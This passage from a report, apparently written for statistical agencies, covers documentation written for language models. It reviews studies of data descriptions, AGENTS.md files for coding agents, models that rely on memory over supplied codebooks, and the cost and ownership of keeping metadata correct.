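| None | 30.1% | 28.9% | 14.7% |
| Corrected by people | 33.3% | 32.2% | 16.5% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 32.1% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
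| Written by Qwen2 | 36.8% | 33.5% | 16.9% |

Human raters preferred GPT-4o's descriptions and often marked Qwen2's as containing superfluous information. Yet all six models did best with Qwen2's, even better than with descriptions that people had carefully corrected. An agency that chose its documentation by staff preference would have picked the version that helped the models less.

The study did not identify which of the extra details helped, and more text does not always help models. Systems in Liao and colleagues' test did better with short notes than with a long document, and Webb's longer descriptions made Census variables harder to tell apart. Adding a few sentences about the right column may therefore help a model even if adding pages of documentation does not.

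If the model and the reviewer need different versions of the documentation, the versions can become inconsistent. An agency might correct the reviewer's summary but not the model's longer text, and the reviewer would then be checking the model's output against a definition the model was never given. Agencies can reduce this risk by storing each fact once, under one identifier, and generating both versions from it.

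### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers have tried documentation written for models on a large scale. More than 60,000 public software projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes for coding agents how the project is organized, which tools to use and which conventions to follow.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The agents worked without a file, with the developers' file, or with a model-generated one. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The generated files lowered it by 2 points, which could also be chance, and increased the cost by 23 percent. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038) but also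 raised costs by up to 19 percent.

The agents did act on the files. They used a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help the agents find the relevant code any sooner.

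*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study, found a similar result with two newer agents. Claude Code completed 53 percent of its runs without a context file and 56 percent with one, while Codex completed 59 percent without one and 57 percent with one. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study was too small to reliably detect even a large effect. In the near-misses, Khatri found that the agents had usually lacked programming skill rather than information about the project.

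One kind of information, a warning about slow tests, did seem to help. When a project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the work took about a quarter less time. This result comes from only a few tasks and is not statistically significant, but it is plausible that the warning helped, because an agent would otherwise have to run the tests to learn how slow they are.

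Data documentation can still be useful to models despite these results. A coding agent can learn what a program does by reading and running it, but a model can't learn what code 3 means in a dataset by running more queries. In Ye's experiment, definitions added at least 26 percentage points on hard questions. The comparison suggests that agencies should concentrate on facts a model cannot find elsewhere and be wary of paying for model-written summaries of what is already in the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends keeping a standing file only if tests show that its benefits justify its permanent cost.

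### When the model prefers its memory

A correct documentation entry has no effect if the model overlooks it or relies more on memorized information. The reviewer may still be misled, because a log showing that the model received the right definition looks like evidence that the model used it.

Some of this happens because systems overlook information. Arda and colleagues counted how often systems left a field on responsible use of the data empty even though the paper contained the information. A single request with the whole paper left the field empty in 2.4 percent of cases. Systems that split the work into several steps did so in 11 to 15 percent, though most of them also had the whole paper. In 8 of 15 such cases from one system, the agent had reported the information under another field or mentioned it while explaining why the field was empty.

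A model's memory can also conflict with the documentation it is given. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on code generation, describes a way to test for this. The researcher asks a question without supplying any text and records the model's answer from memory. The researcher then supplies a text that contradicts the answer, asks again, and sees whether the model follows the text or its memory.

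*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments in which supplied text was least likely to change models' answers about facts that are disputed or change over time. A fact's tendency to change predicted this resistance better than how well known the fact was. This is a problem for official statistics, where definitions, code lists and estimates all get revised. The experiments date from 2024, however, and current models may be easier to correct.

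Supplied texts can also contradict each other, for instance when a search returns both the 2022 and the 2024 code lists. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of conflict. It also reviews evidence that a slight change in the conflict can make the parts of a model that favor supplied text favor memory instead, so adjusting one part is not a dependable fix. A simpler remedy for contradictory texts is for agencies to mark old entries as replaced and link them to the new ones.

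An agency could adapt the test from *That's Deprecated!* to check whether a model uses the codebook when it conflicts with the model's memory. The agency would ask the same question before and after swapping two codes in a private copy of the codebook. If the model writes the same query both times, it is not using the codebook entry.

Text that a model reads can also carry hostile instructions, so agencies need to control who can edit it.

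### Who keeps the entries correct

Most published figures give the minutes or dollars needed per item, not agency budgets. According to Bogdanova and colleagues, a statistician may need several minutes to validate one metadata field. If each field takes five minutes, 10,000 fields would take one person 833 hours, or about five months.

Revising a codebook can take longer than editing its text. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two experts used three methods to improve a codebook for labeling text. Editing it directly took an average of 53 minutes, explaining how they would label examples took 169, and answering questions about the codebook took 179. These averages are rough because there were only two experts, and one of them took 26 minutes with one method and 223 with another.

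Models can check documentation cheaply. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) examined PubChem, a public chemistry database in which about 36 percent of laboratory test records lack a basic description of the test's format. A model could audit 1,000 records for $3 to $9. The paper proposes that models flag inconsistent records, show the text behind each doubt, and send ambiguous cases to human curators.

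This division of labor is sensible, but a model will not flag an error that it shares, so people should also check a random sample of the entries it passed.

Tools for reviewing metadata have their own drawbacks. NORC's *Artificial Intelligence for Enhancing Data Quality, Standardization and Integration* (2026) describes prototypes for US agencies, including one that drafts data dictionaries. An analyst has to approve every step that uses a language model. NORC found that the logs and settings that make such a tool auditable also make it more tiring to use. It partly resolved this by using the tools for first drafts, where precision matters less. The software also needs regular updates as AI services change.

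Responsibility for documentation is often unclear. Bogdanova and colleagues note that metadata usually get fewer quality checks than the data they describe, and want agencies to assign clear roles and ownership. FCSM, the US committee that published Hoppe and colleagues' paper, has proposed a joint federal effort on good practice for metadata and APIs. With shared rules, each agency would not have to write its own, but someone who knows the survey would still have to decide what a code such as −1 means.

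*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to maintain instruction files the way they maintain software settings. For a codebook, this would mean a named owner, a version number and a test after every change. A model can also use corrections to some entries to revise related ones. Cai and colleagues had people correct the full names of some columns, then gave those corrections to the model as it revised other names, and the right columns became easier to find. An owner should review such changes before publishing them, because a mistaken correction would also spread to other entries.

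Answers that people have already used remain wrong after the agency corrects the entry. If each query record includes the entry's identifier and version, the agency can search for every answer that relied on "−1 = not stated" and tell the people who received them. Without that information, it can only publish a notice, which those people may not see.
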